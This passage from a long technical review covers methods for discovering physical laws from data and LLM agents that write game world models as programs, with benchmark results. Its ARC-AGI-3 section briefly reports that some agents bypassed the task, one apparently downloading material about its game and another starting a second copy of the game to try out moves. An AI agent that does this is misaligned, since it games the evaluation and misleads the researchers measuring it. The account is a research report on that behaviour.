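where x is its distance from the centre in centimetres, v its velocity and a its acceleration. The spring causes the first term and friction the second. Recordings of several swings provide four moments, with small errors in two of the accelerations.

| Position x | Velocity v | True acceleration | Measured acceleration |
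|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4.8 | −4.9 |
| 1 | −2 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −8.8 | −8.7 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.2 | −7.2 |

The user doesn't know the law and chooses a library of x, v, x³ and xv. Ordinary regression can fit four measurements exactly with four terms:

a = −4.075x − 0.475v + 0.025x³ + 0.05xv.

The last two terms describe only the measurement errors. SINDy deletes every term whose constant is below a threshold, here 0.1, and fits the remaining terms again:

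a = −3.99x − 0.40v.

The shorter law misses the measurements by up to 0.11, but it is much closer to the true law than the exact fit is. For a weight released at 10 centimetres, the true acceleration is −40. The shorter law gives −39.9 and the exact fit gives −15.8.

In practice, SINDy uses far more measurements and repeats the deleting and refitting until there are no more terms to delete. The result depends on the threshold. If the true damping constant were 0.05, SINDy would delete the damping too, and the predicted weight would swing forever. The result also depends on the units. In metres, the constant of the x³ term would be 250 instead of 0.025 and would survive the threshold, so the user has to put the terms on a common scale first.

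### Networks with conservation or forces built in

A structured network can learn a relationship for which nobody has listed the terms. In 2019, Sam Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski introduced Hamiltonian neural networks, which have the conservation of energy built in. The network receives the position q and momentum p of a system and outputs one number, H, which plays the role of the energy. Hamilton's equations then give the motion:

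dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a weight of mass 1 on the same spring without friction, H = p²/2 + 2q², so the equations give a velocity of p and an acceleration of −4q. Along any motion that obeys Hamilton's equations,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

The network therefore conserves its own version of the energy, whatever it has learned, apart from small errors due to the time steps. A predicted planet cannot steadily gain energy and fly away, as happened in some of the transformer experiments. But the damped weight loses energy, so a basic Hamiltonian network cannot describe it.

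A graph network instead represents each body as a point and each interaction as a line between two points. One shared function calculates the force for every pair, and the program adds up the forces on each body.

### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of data for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Each body had one adjustable number. For each of the 465 pairs, the network calculated a force from the two bodies' numbers and the displacement between them. The program then divided the total force on each body by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusted the network and the numbers together until the accelerations matched the data, so the numbers came to act as masses.

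The network's accelerations were off by about 0.2%, and its predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. The team then ran PySR, a symbolic regression program, on 500 examples of the force the network had learned. PySR scores each formula by how much accuracy it gains for its added complexity. Among more than a hundred million formulas, the highest score went to

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

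where **r** is the displacement and r its length. This is Newton's law, because **r**/r³ has a length of 1/r². With the formula in place of the network, the team estimated the masses again, and their average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The resulting orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. The network's small errors did not follow any short formula, so the preference for short formulas removed them. But when Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression to a transformer they had trained on orbits, they got a different wrong formula for each sample.

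### How much the designers supplied

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the result was only possible because they built in several assumptions. They divided force by mass to get acceleration (Newton's second law) and made the forces between each pair of bodies equal and opposite (his third). They also assumed that forces act between pairs and add up, and that only relative positions matter. During training they rotated the solar system at random so that the network would not favour any direction in space.

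Some of their technical choices also made this particular law easy to find. They had the network predict the logarithm of the force from the logarithm of each distance. Newton's law is a straight line on those scales, because doubling the distance always lowers the logarithm of the force by the same amount. They also gave PySR the distance as an input and allowed it only the four arithmetic operations. The positions came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates them from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they were much smoother than raw telescope observations.

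The search still had to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance, and to estimate the masses. That is a real result, but it fills in one law within a mechanics that the designers already knew. Liu and colleagues say that such systems "bake in" the physics. In 2012, Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that the scoring method of an older program, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described in 2009, already assumed Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations. Schmidt and Lipson had said that the program found natural laws in recordings of pendulums without prior knowledge of physics.

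Most of what Lemos and colleagues built in is general, though. The same pairwise network could learn the force of a spring or the force between electric charges. Fang and colleagues built even less into AI-Newton, a 2025 system. They gave it no concept of mass, energy or force, and it recovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from 46 simulated experiments. They still decided how the system may combine quantities into new concepts.

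### Where these methods fail

Noise is a particular problem for SINDy, because it needs accelerations and a camera records only positions. The usual estimate is

a ≈ (x₊ − 2x + x₋) / Δt²,

where x₋, x and x₊ are three successive positions and Δt is the time between them. If each position is off by up to 0.005 centimetres, the acceleration can be off by up to 2 with a time step of a tenth of a second. With a hundredth of a second, it can be off by up to 200, while the true accelerations in the table are below 9. Longer steps reduce this error but blur the motion.

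Hidden variables cause errors that more computing power cannot correct. Lemos and colleagues estimated the masses of Mercury and Venus poorly at first because neither planet has a moon, so both have little effect on the other bodies. When a search stalls, the data may not contain the answer. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) criticises several well-known AI scientific discovery systems because none of them seems to test for this.

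The number of candidate terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A library of all products of up to three factors has 10 terms for two variables and 286 for ten. The 31 bodies in the solar-system study have 186 coordinates of position and velocity, which would give about 1.1 million terms. The graph network avoids this by learning one function for all pairs of bodies.

The most basic failure occurs when the library lacks the right terms. Suppose a force follows 1/r² and is 1, 0.25 and 0.11 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. A library of 1, r and r² can fit these values exactly. But at a distance of 4, the fitted formula gives a force of 0.58, more than nine times the true value of 0.06, and it keeps rising beyond that. A physicist would include 1/r² in the library, and an LLM might do the same.

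### An LLM as a source of formulas

*LLM-SR* (2024) introduced the best-known method that uses an LLM in this way. The LLM receives a description of the problem and the meaning of each variable, and writes possible laws as short Python functions with the constants left open. An ordinary optimiser fits the constants to the data, and the method scores each function by its remaining error. It keeps the best functions in separate pools and includes examples from these pools in later prompts for the LLM to change and combine.

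The loop works as in evolutionary symbolic regression, but the LLM's proposals replace random mutations. Given that the data come from a damped spring, an LLM will probably propose −kx − cv at once, and the optimiser then fits k at about 4 and c at about 0.4. An LLM can also choose the library of candidate terms for SINDy. Mower and Bou-Ammar tried this in 2025 on 198 systems and reported a 20% improvement over the best alternative.

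Success on the damped spring would show little about whether a method can discover laws, because the formula is in mechanics textbooks. The standard test of symbolic regression has the same weakness, because its 100 equations come from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had a small LLM, Llama-3.1-8B, propose formulas for these equations. The model's error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests that it was recalling the equations.

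Their own benchmark has 239 problems in two groups. The 111 LSR-Transform problems rearrange the Feynman equations to solve for a different variable, much as d = ½gt² can be rearranged into t = √(2d/g). The team left out any rearranged problem that an LLM could solve without seeing the data. The 128 LSR-Synth problems, from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a reaction rate might include kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. GPT-4o suggested the terms and judged whether they were new, and two experts checked that the results were plausible.

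The main score is symbolic accuracy, the share of problems for which the formula has the right form, regardless of its constants. LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini got the best result on LSR-Transform, 31.5%. GPT-4o-mini alone, without any data, got 7.2%, so recall probably accounts for part of the success despite the precautions.

Shojaee and colleagues also report a best score of 28.1% on LSR-Synth, but only for its 25 materials science problems. Across all four fields, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini averaged about 14%. LaSR, which adds ideas from an LLM to PySR, averaged about 11% with the same LLM.

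A wrong formula can still fit the data well. On the materials problems, LLM-SR's predictions were within 10% of the true values in 88% of cases, although only 20% of its formulas had the right form. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) likewise found that a better numerical fit does not necessarily mean that a method has recovered the true formula. However, methods that recovered the right form more often also had smaller errors outside the range of the training data.

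Newer methods have made only modest progress. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (October 2026) reported that HarnessSR scored 10.3% to 12.7% on LSR-Synth, depending on the LLM. In the same comparison, LLM-SR scored about 5%, as did PySR, which uses no LLM. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Shojaee and colleagues because a different LLM judged the formulas. On LSR-Transform, *AutoSR* (2026) recovered six equations in 6 to 16 minutes each, but these were selected examples and don't give an overall success rate. The HarnessSR comparison used LLMs with 20 to 35 billion weights, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

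### Altered laws and chosen experiments

LLM-SRBench supplies the data before the search begins. In *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), LLM agents instead choose their own experiments. Its 324 tasks span 12 areas of physics, and each uses an altered version of a known law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of a gravitational force that falls off as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r².

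An agent that repeats the textbook law will therefore be wrong, but most of the textbook law is still useful. If the agent assumes that the force depends on the product of the masses and some power of the distance, it can find the power from two measurements. When the distance quadruples, the force falls to an eighth, so the power is -1.5, because 4^1.5 is 8.

GPT-5 found the right form of the law in 72.9% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 65.0%, while the three LLMs without extended reasoning stayed below 10%. When the most heavily altered laws were part of a complex system, GPT-5 found the right form in only 29.9% of tasks. Even the lowest noise level tested, 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13% to 15%.

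Code helped the weaker models, which had trouble with arithmetic, but GPT-5's score fell slightly, to 69.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models start fitting functions too early and settle for a good-enough formula, though they note that their evidence is only correlational. They did not test conventional symbolic regression because it cannot run the benchmark's experiments. NewtonBench therefore doesn't show whether an LLM finds these laws better than a program that searches without one.

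The newest NewtonBench scores, from November 2026, are for smaller models. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system that records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and requires the LLM to check its final answer against this record. With the system, Muse-Glimmer-30B's score rose from 66.5% to 72.1%, close to GPT-5's score a year earlier. It still solved only 16.7% of the hardest tasks.

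Many failures came from handling evidence badly. Of 243 attempts by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite without the record, 25% contained claims that the model's own data did not support, and in 16% the model recognised conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. The record reduced these figures to 20% and 10%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* also found that agents do not consistently choose the best law among their own candidates. Both findings favour LLM-SR's approach, in which the LLM proposes laws and an ordinary program scores them.

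Finding laws is much harder for agents when they aren't told which quantities matter. *DiscoverPhysics* criticizes earlier interactive benchmarks for supplying a known set of relevant variables. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved 3% of the paper's invented worlds at the first attempt with the same record-keeping system, and the best of the three models solved 15%. The benchmarks use different criteria for success, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

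### Pretraining on tables instead of text

An LLM's advantage could come from physics in its training text or from broad pretraining of any kind. Tabular foundation models help separate these explanations because they are pretrained networks that have not learned from physics books. They fill in missing values in tables, much as an LLM continues text. Most have trained only on artificial tables, which a program generates from random cause-and-effect relationships with added noise.

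*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four tabular foundation models on data from 316 physical equations: 120 from the Feynman collection, 111 from LSR-Transform and 85 from LSR-Synth. Each model received 50, 200 or 2,000 examples and predicted new values inside or outside the range of those examples. The six baselines, which included linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, learned each equation from scratch.

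The pretrained models generally beat the baselines, even after Tenachi and colleagues had tuned the baselines for each task. The best, TabPFN-3, led in nearly every comparison. The researchers examined the training data of the two models that had learned from real tables and found no physical law in either collection. Their statistical test also found no sign of leaked data, though it could have missed a small effect. General pretraining can therefore provide a useful bias for physical data even when it contains no physics. But the results only rank the models against baselines that don't search for formulas, so they don't show how the models compare with symbolic regression.

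The team also found that the two TabPFN models overestimated their uncertainty on data without noise. A model's range of uncertainty should shrink as its predictions improve, so that an 80% range still contains about 80% of the true values. For the TabPFN models, the share rose to nearly 100%, as if the ranges allowed for noise that was not there.

The models also showed no sign of using physical units, which can determine much of a law's form. For example, if the period of a pendulum depends only on its length L and the gravitational acceleration g, it must be proportional to √(L/g), because no other combination of the two has units of time.

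The models' most important limit was that they extrapolated the damped oscillator's motion poorly. Given 200 noise-free points from the start of the motion, all four fitted those points, but their predictions beyond them flattened out within about half a swing. The two-term law from the SINDy example would predict that the weight keeps swinging and slowing down, however long it was run, so finding the right equation matters more outside the range of the data than having a good general predictor.

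### What the training text adds

In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) more directly measured the LLM's contribution to finding that equation. They ran the same search on 129 LSR-Synth problems and changed only the source of the candidate terms. One source was a fixed library of 10 to 60 terms per problem, such as powers, sines, exponentials and logarithms, chosen without regard to what the variables meant. The other was an LLM that proposed 14 terms for each problem, plus products of these terms.

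The table gives the percentage of problems solved according to each of three measures. The first requires nearly all predictions in the training range to be within 1% of the true value. The second requires an almost perfect fit both inside and outside that range, and the third is symbolic accuracy.

| Source of terms | Within 1% | Inside and outside range | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full library | 77.7 | 39.5 | 19.8 |
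| LLM, told what the variables mean | 49.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| LLM, not told | 41.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Full library and LLM, told | 77.3 | 39.3 | 18.8 |
| Powers and products only | 27.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Powers and products, and LLM, told | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.1 |

The full library did much better than the LLM, and adding the LLM's terms to it made no real difference. The library's symbolic accuracy of 19.8% is higher than HarnessSR's, although the two studies judged formulas by different rules. LSR-Synth protects against memorised equations, but most of its new equations consist of familiar parts that a list of standard functions already covers.

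The LLM helped when the library lacked useful terms. When the library had no exponentials, sines or similar functions, the search solved 27.5% of the problems by the first measure, and adding the LLM's terms more than doubled that share. Telling the LLM what the variables meant also raised its success rate on the strictest numerical test from 6.6% to 13.8%. The complete equations were new, so the LLM could not have recalled them whole. Its training text helped by linking each kind of problem, such as a chemical reaction, to the terms that usually describe it.

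This link should matter more for larger problems. The LSR-Synth problems have at most three variables, so 60 terms can cover most of what they require. With ten or more variables, a complete library quickly becomes too large to search, and a good guess about which terms to try could eliminate most of the search. Yao and colleagues did not test such problems.

Recall accounts for the rest of the LLM's contribution. It explains much of the success on the original Feynman equations and the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini scored on LSR-Transform without data. Benchmark designers rightly try to exclude recall, because it does not show that a method can find an unknown law. But an engineer modelling a real spring has no reason to exclude it, because most everyday systems obey laws that are already in textbooks. If an LLM recalls the right law, the engineer has only a few constants left to measure.

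## Agent experiments: language models that write their world model as a program

A program world model helps an agent decide what to do because it predicts the next state for any action, including actions nobody has tried. In a growing number of agents, an LLM writes such a program, usually in Python, and a planner uses it to search for a good course of action. Most of the experiments use games, where a computer can check every prediction exactly.

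### Writing, checking and repairing

The agent starts with a record of transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. The LLM reads some of them, often together with a description of the game, and writes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent then runs the function on every transition in the record. If a result is wrong, the LLM receives the failed case and repairs the code. Once the function reproduces the whole record, a planner uses it to search for actions that lead to the goal. The agent carries out those actions and adds the resulting transitions to the record.

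```
record  = transitions seen so far
program = LLM writes next_state(state, action)

repeat until the goal is reached:
    failed = transitions in record that program gets wrong
    if there are any failed:
        program = LLM repairs program, given a failed transition
    else:
        plan = planner searches program for a route to the goal
        if there is no plan: LLM revises program, or agent explores
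        for each action in plan:
            carry out the action and add the result to record
            if the result differs from the prediction: drop the plan
```

Suppose a player has to reach a treasure at the end of a corridor. The agent presses "right" four times. The player moves one square on each of the first three presses, then stops at a door. A program that always adds 1 to the player's column fails on the fourth transition. The LLM could repair it with a rule that doors always block the player. The program would then match all four transitions, but the planner would find no route to the treasure. The LLM could instead write that a door blocks only a player without a key. This rule fits the transitions equally well, and with it the agent can plan to fetch the key in the corner and try the door. If the door stays shut, the LLM has a new failed case to learn from.

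The example also shows why the LLM acts as a prior over programs. By Bayes' rule,

P(program | record) ∝ P(record | program) · P(program).

For a program without randomness, P(record | program) is 1 if the program reproduces the record and 0 if it doesn't, so an ordinary computer can work it out. P(program) is the prior, the plausibility of the program before any observations. The LLM supplies it through the programs it tends to write. Solomonoff's prior would favour the rule that the door never opens, because that rule is shorter. An LLM will probably suggest that the key opens the door, because it was trained on a great deal of text and code in which keys open doors. This suggestion will be wrong in a game where keys do something else, but checking the program against the record can expose the mistake.

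### WorldCoder

Many later agents follow the design of WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024. As *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it, WorldCoder first collects random transitions, then has the LLM write one function for the next state and another for the reward. It revises the code when a prediction fails or when the planner cannot find a way to reach the goal. It therefore favours programs in which the goal can be reached. When the agent acts on such a program, it either reaches the goal or finds a counterexample that matters for reaching it.

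Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, reran WorldCoder with a recent small model, GPT-6 Luna, on six tasks from MiniGrid, a set of grid rooms with keys, doors and boxes. In four of them, WorldCoder's first attempt took between 2.1 and 3.9 times as many actions as the best solution, and it mastered each task within 11 attempts. In a fifth task, which required unlocking a door and picking up an object, the planner used up 24 hours of computing time without finding a plan, so WorldCoder never got to the sixth. Courtis and colleagues attribute this failure to the planner searching without any guidance. A program can therefore be good enough to predict with and still be of little use if the planner has too many possibilities to try. WorldCoder also failed to master a three-box version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

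### Many small programs

WorldCoder writes a single program for the whole world. This is difficult in a game with many moving objects, where one bad line can spoil every prediction. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had an LLM write hundreds of small programs instead. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a horizontal velocity of −2. The system combines them by multiplication:

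P(o′ | h) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | h)^θᵢ,

where o′ is the next observation, h is the history of observations and actions, pᵢ is the prediction of program i and θᵢ is its weight. A program has no effect on features it doesn't mention.

Suppose one program gives a velocity of −2 a probability of 0.8 and a velocity of 0 a probability of 0.2, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. If both programs have a weight of 1, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so −2 has a probability of 63%. If the second program proves unreliable on the data and its weight falls to 0.5, the probability of −2 rises to 72%. At a weight of zero, it is 80%, the same as the first program's prediction. The system fits all the weights to the observed transitions and deletes programs whose weights are very low.

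Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, the table-tennis game Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb, jump and avoid a skull to reach a key. The system saw a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. The researchers also built altered versions of both games, for which they gave no demonstration. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge had a new map with more enemies and ladders.

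The table compares PoE-World with three other approaches. PPO is a standard method that trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, without a world model. The direct LLM agent reasons in text and picks each action itself. Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player got the key.

| Agent | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma | Montezuma, rearranged |
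|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct LLM agent | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned far more from little data than the other methods, and performed almost as well when the objects were rearranged. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it at Pong, but with enough training PPO won easily, while PoE-World lost by about 21 points to 9. The Montezuma's Revenge scores also look more reliable than they are, since in a separate count of planning attempts the agent succeeded in five of nine on the original map and four of nine on the new one.

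The PoE-World model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's has fewer than 100, and it let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. Both systems receive a list of objects with positions and velocities, rather than pixels, from a detection program, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct by hand for each game. The experiment therefore shows how well an LLM can write rules of motion when the objects are already identified.

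### Board and card games

When the rules are available in writing, the LLM's job is closer to translation. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and records of five random playthroughs of each. The team had invented four of the games, so the LLM could not have seen code for them. The LLM wrote a program for each game, and the system turned every recorded transition into a test. The system kept several versions of the program and chose which to repair next, favouring those that passed many tests or had undergone few repairs.

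In half of the games, including poker, players cannot see the whole state. For these games, the LLM also wrote a function to guess the hidden part, and a test checked whether the guess would have produced what the player saw. The agent then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out imagined games and tries promising moves more often.

The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games, with Gemini choosing its moves directly from the same information. The exception was Hand of War, one of the invented card games. In the five games without hidden information, the agent beat Gemini every time and played about as well as an agent that used the official game code. Gin rummy was harder to translate into code because its scoring is complicated. After 500 calls to the LLM, the program still mispredicted about a quarter of the test transitions.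 The agent kept up with Gemini in that game only because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited.

The agent with the program could search thousands of positions, which Gemini could not do when it chose moves directly. The results therefore show the combined value of the program and the search. This is still a fair comparison of two ways to use an LLM, because a fast program makes such a search practical.

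### Worlds with chance

A single failed prediction refutes a program without randomness, but if a zombie moves at random, even the right program will often get its next step wrong. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *One Life to Learn*, using Crafter-OO, their version of a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Their system, OneLife, learned from a single episode in which an LLM explored the game without rewards or goals. The LLM had only general information about survival games, such as the fact that some creatures are hostile.

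OneLife also multiplies the weighted predictions of small programs, but each program has a condition under which it applies. When no zombie is near, a rule about zombies makes no prediction and the system leaves its weight unchanged. To test the model, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with 6 to 10 states that break a rule of the game, for example by letting the player make a stone pickaxe without the materials. OneLife rated the true state most probable in 18.7% of cases. With PoE-World's method of fitting the weights, the figure was 10.8%. Random guessing scored 8.5%, and WorldCoder, which assumes a world without chance, scored 0%.

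OneLife did better than the alternatives but was still usually wrong. On a finer ranking measure, it did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. It also correctly predicted which of two plans would work better in each of three tasks, such as making a sword before fighting two zombies. This is weak evidence that the model is good enough for planning, because the researchers wrote the plans and random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

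CASSANDRA, a system by Lymperopoulos and colleagues, divides the work differently. An LLM writes code for everything that follows fixed rules, such as paying for an oven. A graph of causes and effects covers the rest, and small neural networks estimate how each quantity varies with its causes. The LLM proposes the graph and rates how plausible each revision is, while a search revises the graph to fit the data better. In a simulated coffee shop, the search found that happier customers bring in more customers on the same day, which was not in the description.

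The coffee-shop model learned from 90 recorded runs by a simple agent. The table compares the full system with three versions that treat chance differently. The error is the typical difference between predicted and actual money after one step.

| Model of the uncertain quantities | Error in predicted money | Money after 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Graph from LLM and data | 128.8 | 9,951 |
| Each quantity on its own | 126.1 | 4,853 |
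| Graph from data, without the LLM | 127.3 | 1,670 |
| Chain in random order | 133.2 | 988 |

The four models predict the next step about equally well, but the planner earned ten times as much with the best model as with the worst. Conditions in the shop change slowly, so even a model with the wrong causes predicts the next day almost correctly. A planner, however, must predict the effects of its own actions, which is the barometer problem again. The LLM's causal knowledge evidently helped, since the planner made much worse decisions with the graph that lacked it.

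In a harder simulation of an amusement park, the CASSANDRA model learned from 84 runs by a planner with access to the real simulator. On new park layouts, the agent avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in about 95% of its 36 runs. An agent with the same planner and WALL-E, a method in which an LLM predicts the next state directly, did so in 27% of runs. All the systems used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. A stronger LLM might narrow the gap in accuracy, but it would not necessarily make WALL-E faster. Each WALL-E prediction took about 20 times as long as one from CASSANDRA, and the agents had equal time to plan.

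The park also shows a limit of the LLM's prior. Each duplicate of an attraction adds less excitement than the one before, by a formula that the documentation doesn't give. An adapted version of WorldCoder never found that formula and stopped improving after explaining 86.7% of the training transitions.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 provides no written rules. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and accepts a few actions. The player has to discover what the actions do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning, and later levels introduce new mechanics. The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes in each completed level with the number taken by people new to the game. Every experiment adds to the agent's count, so it cannot score well by trying everything.

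When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's verified results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

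Agents with program world models had already reached high scores on the public games using weaker LLMs. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes one built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent writes Python files that reconstruct the state from the screen, predict what each action does, draw the predicted screen and search for a plan. One checking program replays every earlier action and compares the drawn screens with the real ones, cell by cell. A second carries out a plan in the real game and stops at the first difference. At regular points, the system prompts the LLM to simplify its code by replacing special cases with general rules, as an informal substitute for minimising description length.

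With GPT-5.5, this agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12%. With the older GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and averaged 41.29%. The agent attempted each game only once and kept nothing from one game to the next. Rodionov had to discard some earlier results because agents had bypassed the task. One had apparently downloaded material about its game from the internet. Another had started a second copy of the game to try out moves, which gave it a perfect world model without having to learn one.

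### Does the agent need the program?

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, simplification and checking, so its score didn't show which of them mattered. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them in experiments that ended in July 2026. The study compared four agents:

- The text agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
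- The program agent also has to maintain the description as a working program, in whatever form it likes.
- The simplifying agent receives regular requests to make that program simpler and more general.
- The verifying agent receives the same requests, and also has to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, using a fixed program layout and ready-made checking tools.

All four agents could run Python at any time. The text agent could write a short script to test an idea or search for a route, but it didn't have to build a lasting simulator. Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two LLMs at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 400 attempts. A follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol compared only the text and verifying agents, in a slightly improved version of the system. The table gives the mean scores in percent.

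| LLM and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplifying | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The choice of LLM and the reasoning effort affected the score most. Averaged over the four agents, the score rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. The differences between the agents were usually smaller.

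On its own, having to maintain a program lowered the score by an average of 1.8 points compared with text over the first four rows. Simplification then added 4.0 points and verification another 4.5. The benefit therefore seems to come from shortening the program and checking it against the record, rather than from writing the hypothesis as code. This fits the argument from description length. But simplification lowered the score in the weakest setting, perhaps because the LLM was rearranging a program that was still wrong.

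The verifying agent came first in every row, but in the first four rows it used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much computation as the text agent, measured by a weighted count of tokens. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both agents completed all 183 levels. The text agent took 10,111 actions and the verifying agent 7,758, compared with 17,135 for people. Rodionov concludes that the strongest model did not need any of the three additions to complete the public games efficiently.

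The smaller differences could be due to luck. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verifying agent scored under 5% on one game in which the simplifying agent scored 100%. A failure of that size in one of 25 games lowers the mean by almost 4 points, more than the 2.3 points separating the text and verifying agents in that row. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 after the games were public, so their training data may include the games. Verification was also added together with templates and tools, which may account for part of its advantage.

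Even taken at face value, the study does not show that an LLM can do without compact models, because the text agent's description is a short model and the agent could turn any part of it into code when it needed exact results. No agent had to predict every screen without running code. Courtis and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 on its own, at high effort, scores 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, while Rodionov's text agent scored 58.9% with the same LLM and effort. The conditions may not match exactly, but the gap is so large that the files, the tools and the continuous conversation must account for much of it. A capable LLM that has these seems able to decide when a program is worth writing.

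### Finding the evidence

A program can only explain what the agent has seen. ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some, the LLM noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. In others, it wrongly applied an idea from a familiar game, or completed a level without learning a rule it needed later.

Courtis and colleagues designed OPINE-World to look for missing evidence. It keeps written notes for ideas that are still vague, a program for those it can state exactly, and a count of what happened each time an action affected a type of object. The games involve no chance, so if pressing a button opens a door on three occasions and not on two others, the outcome must depend on something that the model has left out. Each group of cases has a priority of

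1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of cases).

The button has a priority of 1 − 3/6, or 0.5, the same as an action the agent has tried only once. An action that had the same effect nine times out of nine has a priority of only 0.1, so the agent has little reason to test it again.

OPINE-World scored 84.3% with GPT-5.5 and 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8 on the public games. When the researchers removed the counts and priorities, the score with Claude fell to 58.2%, and the number of completed games dropped from 20 to 12. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the reduced version discovered 449 distinct effects and correctly modelled 96.4% of them, while the full version discovered 920 and correctly modelled 99.9%. The LLM was therefore good at modelling the effects it discovered, and it failed mostly because it had not discovered the relevant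 ones.

### Accurate models that lose

All these agents accept a program once it reproduces enough of the record. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a program can pass such a test without error and still lead to bad decisions. The paper uses a small chess game from the study by Lehrach and colleagues and adds the rule that if neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players. Games between players who plan ahead tend to end either quickly or very late. In the original version, 43% of them reached the move limit, compared with 3% of random games.

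A model without the rule can make no errors on random games and be correct on more than 98% of the states that its own planner visits. In 2,400 games, a planner with this model won 40.4% against an opponent with the correct model, counting draws as half a win. When both planners had the correct model, the figure was 49.5%. Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete model by hand to isolate the effect. When an LLM wrote it from incomplete rules, 9 of 20 programs passed the test on random games, and they lost by a wider margin.

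The expected harm is

danger = c · (1 − r)ᴺ,

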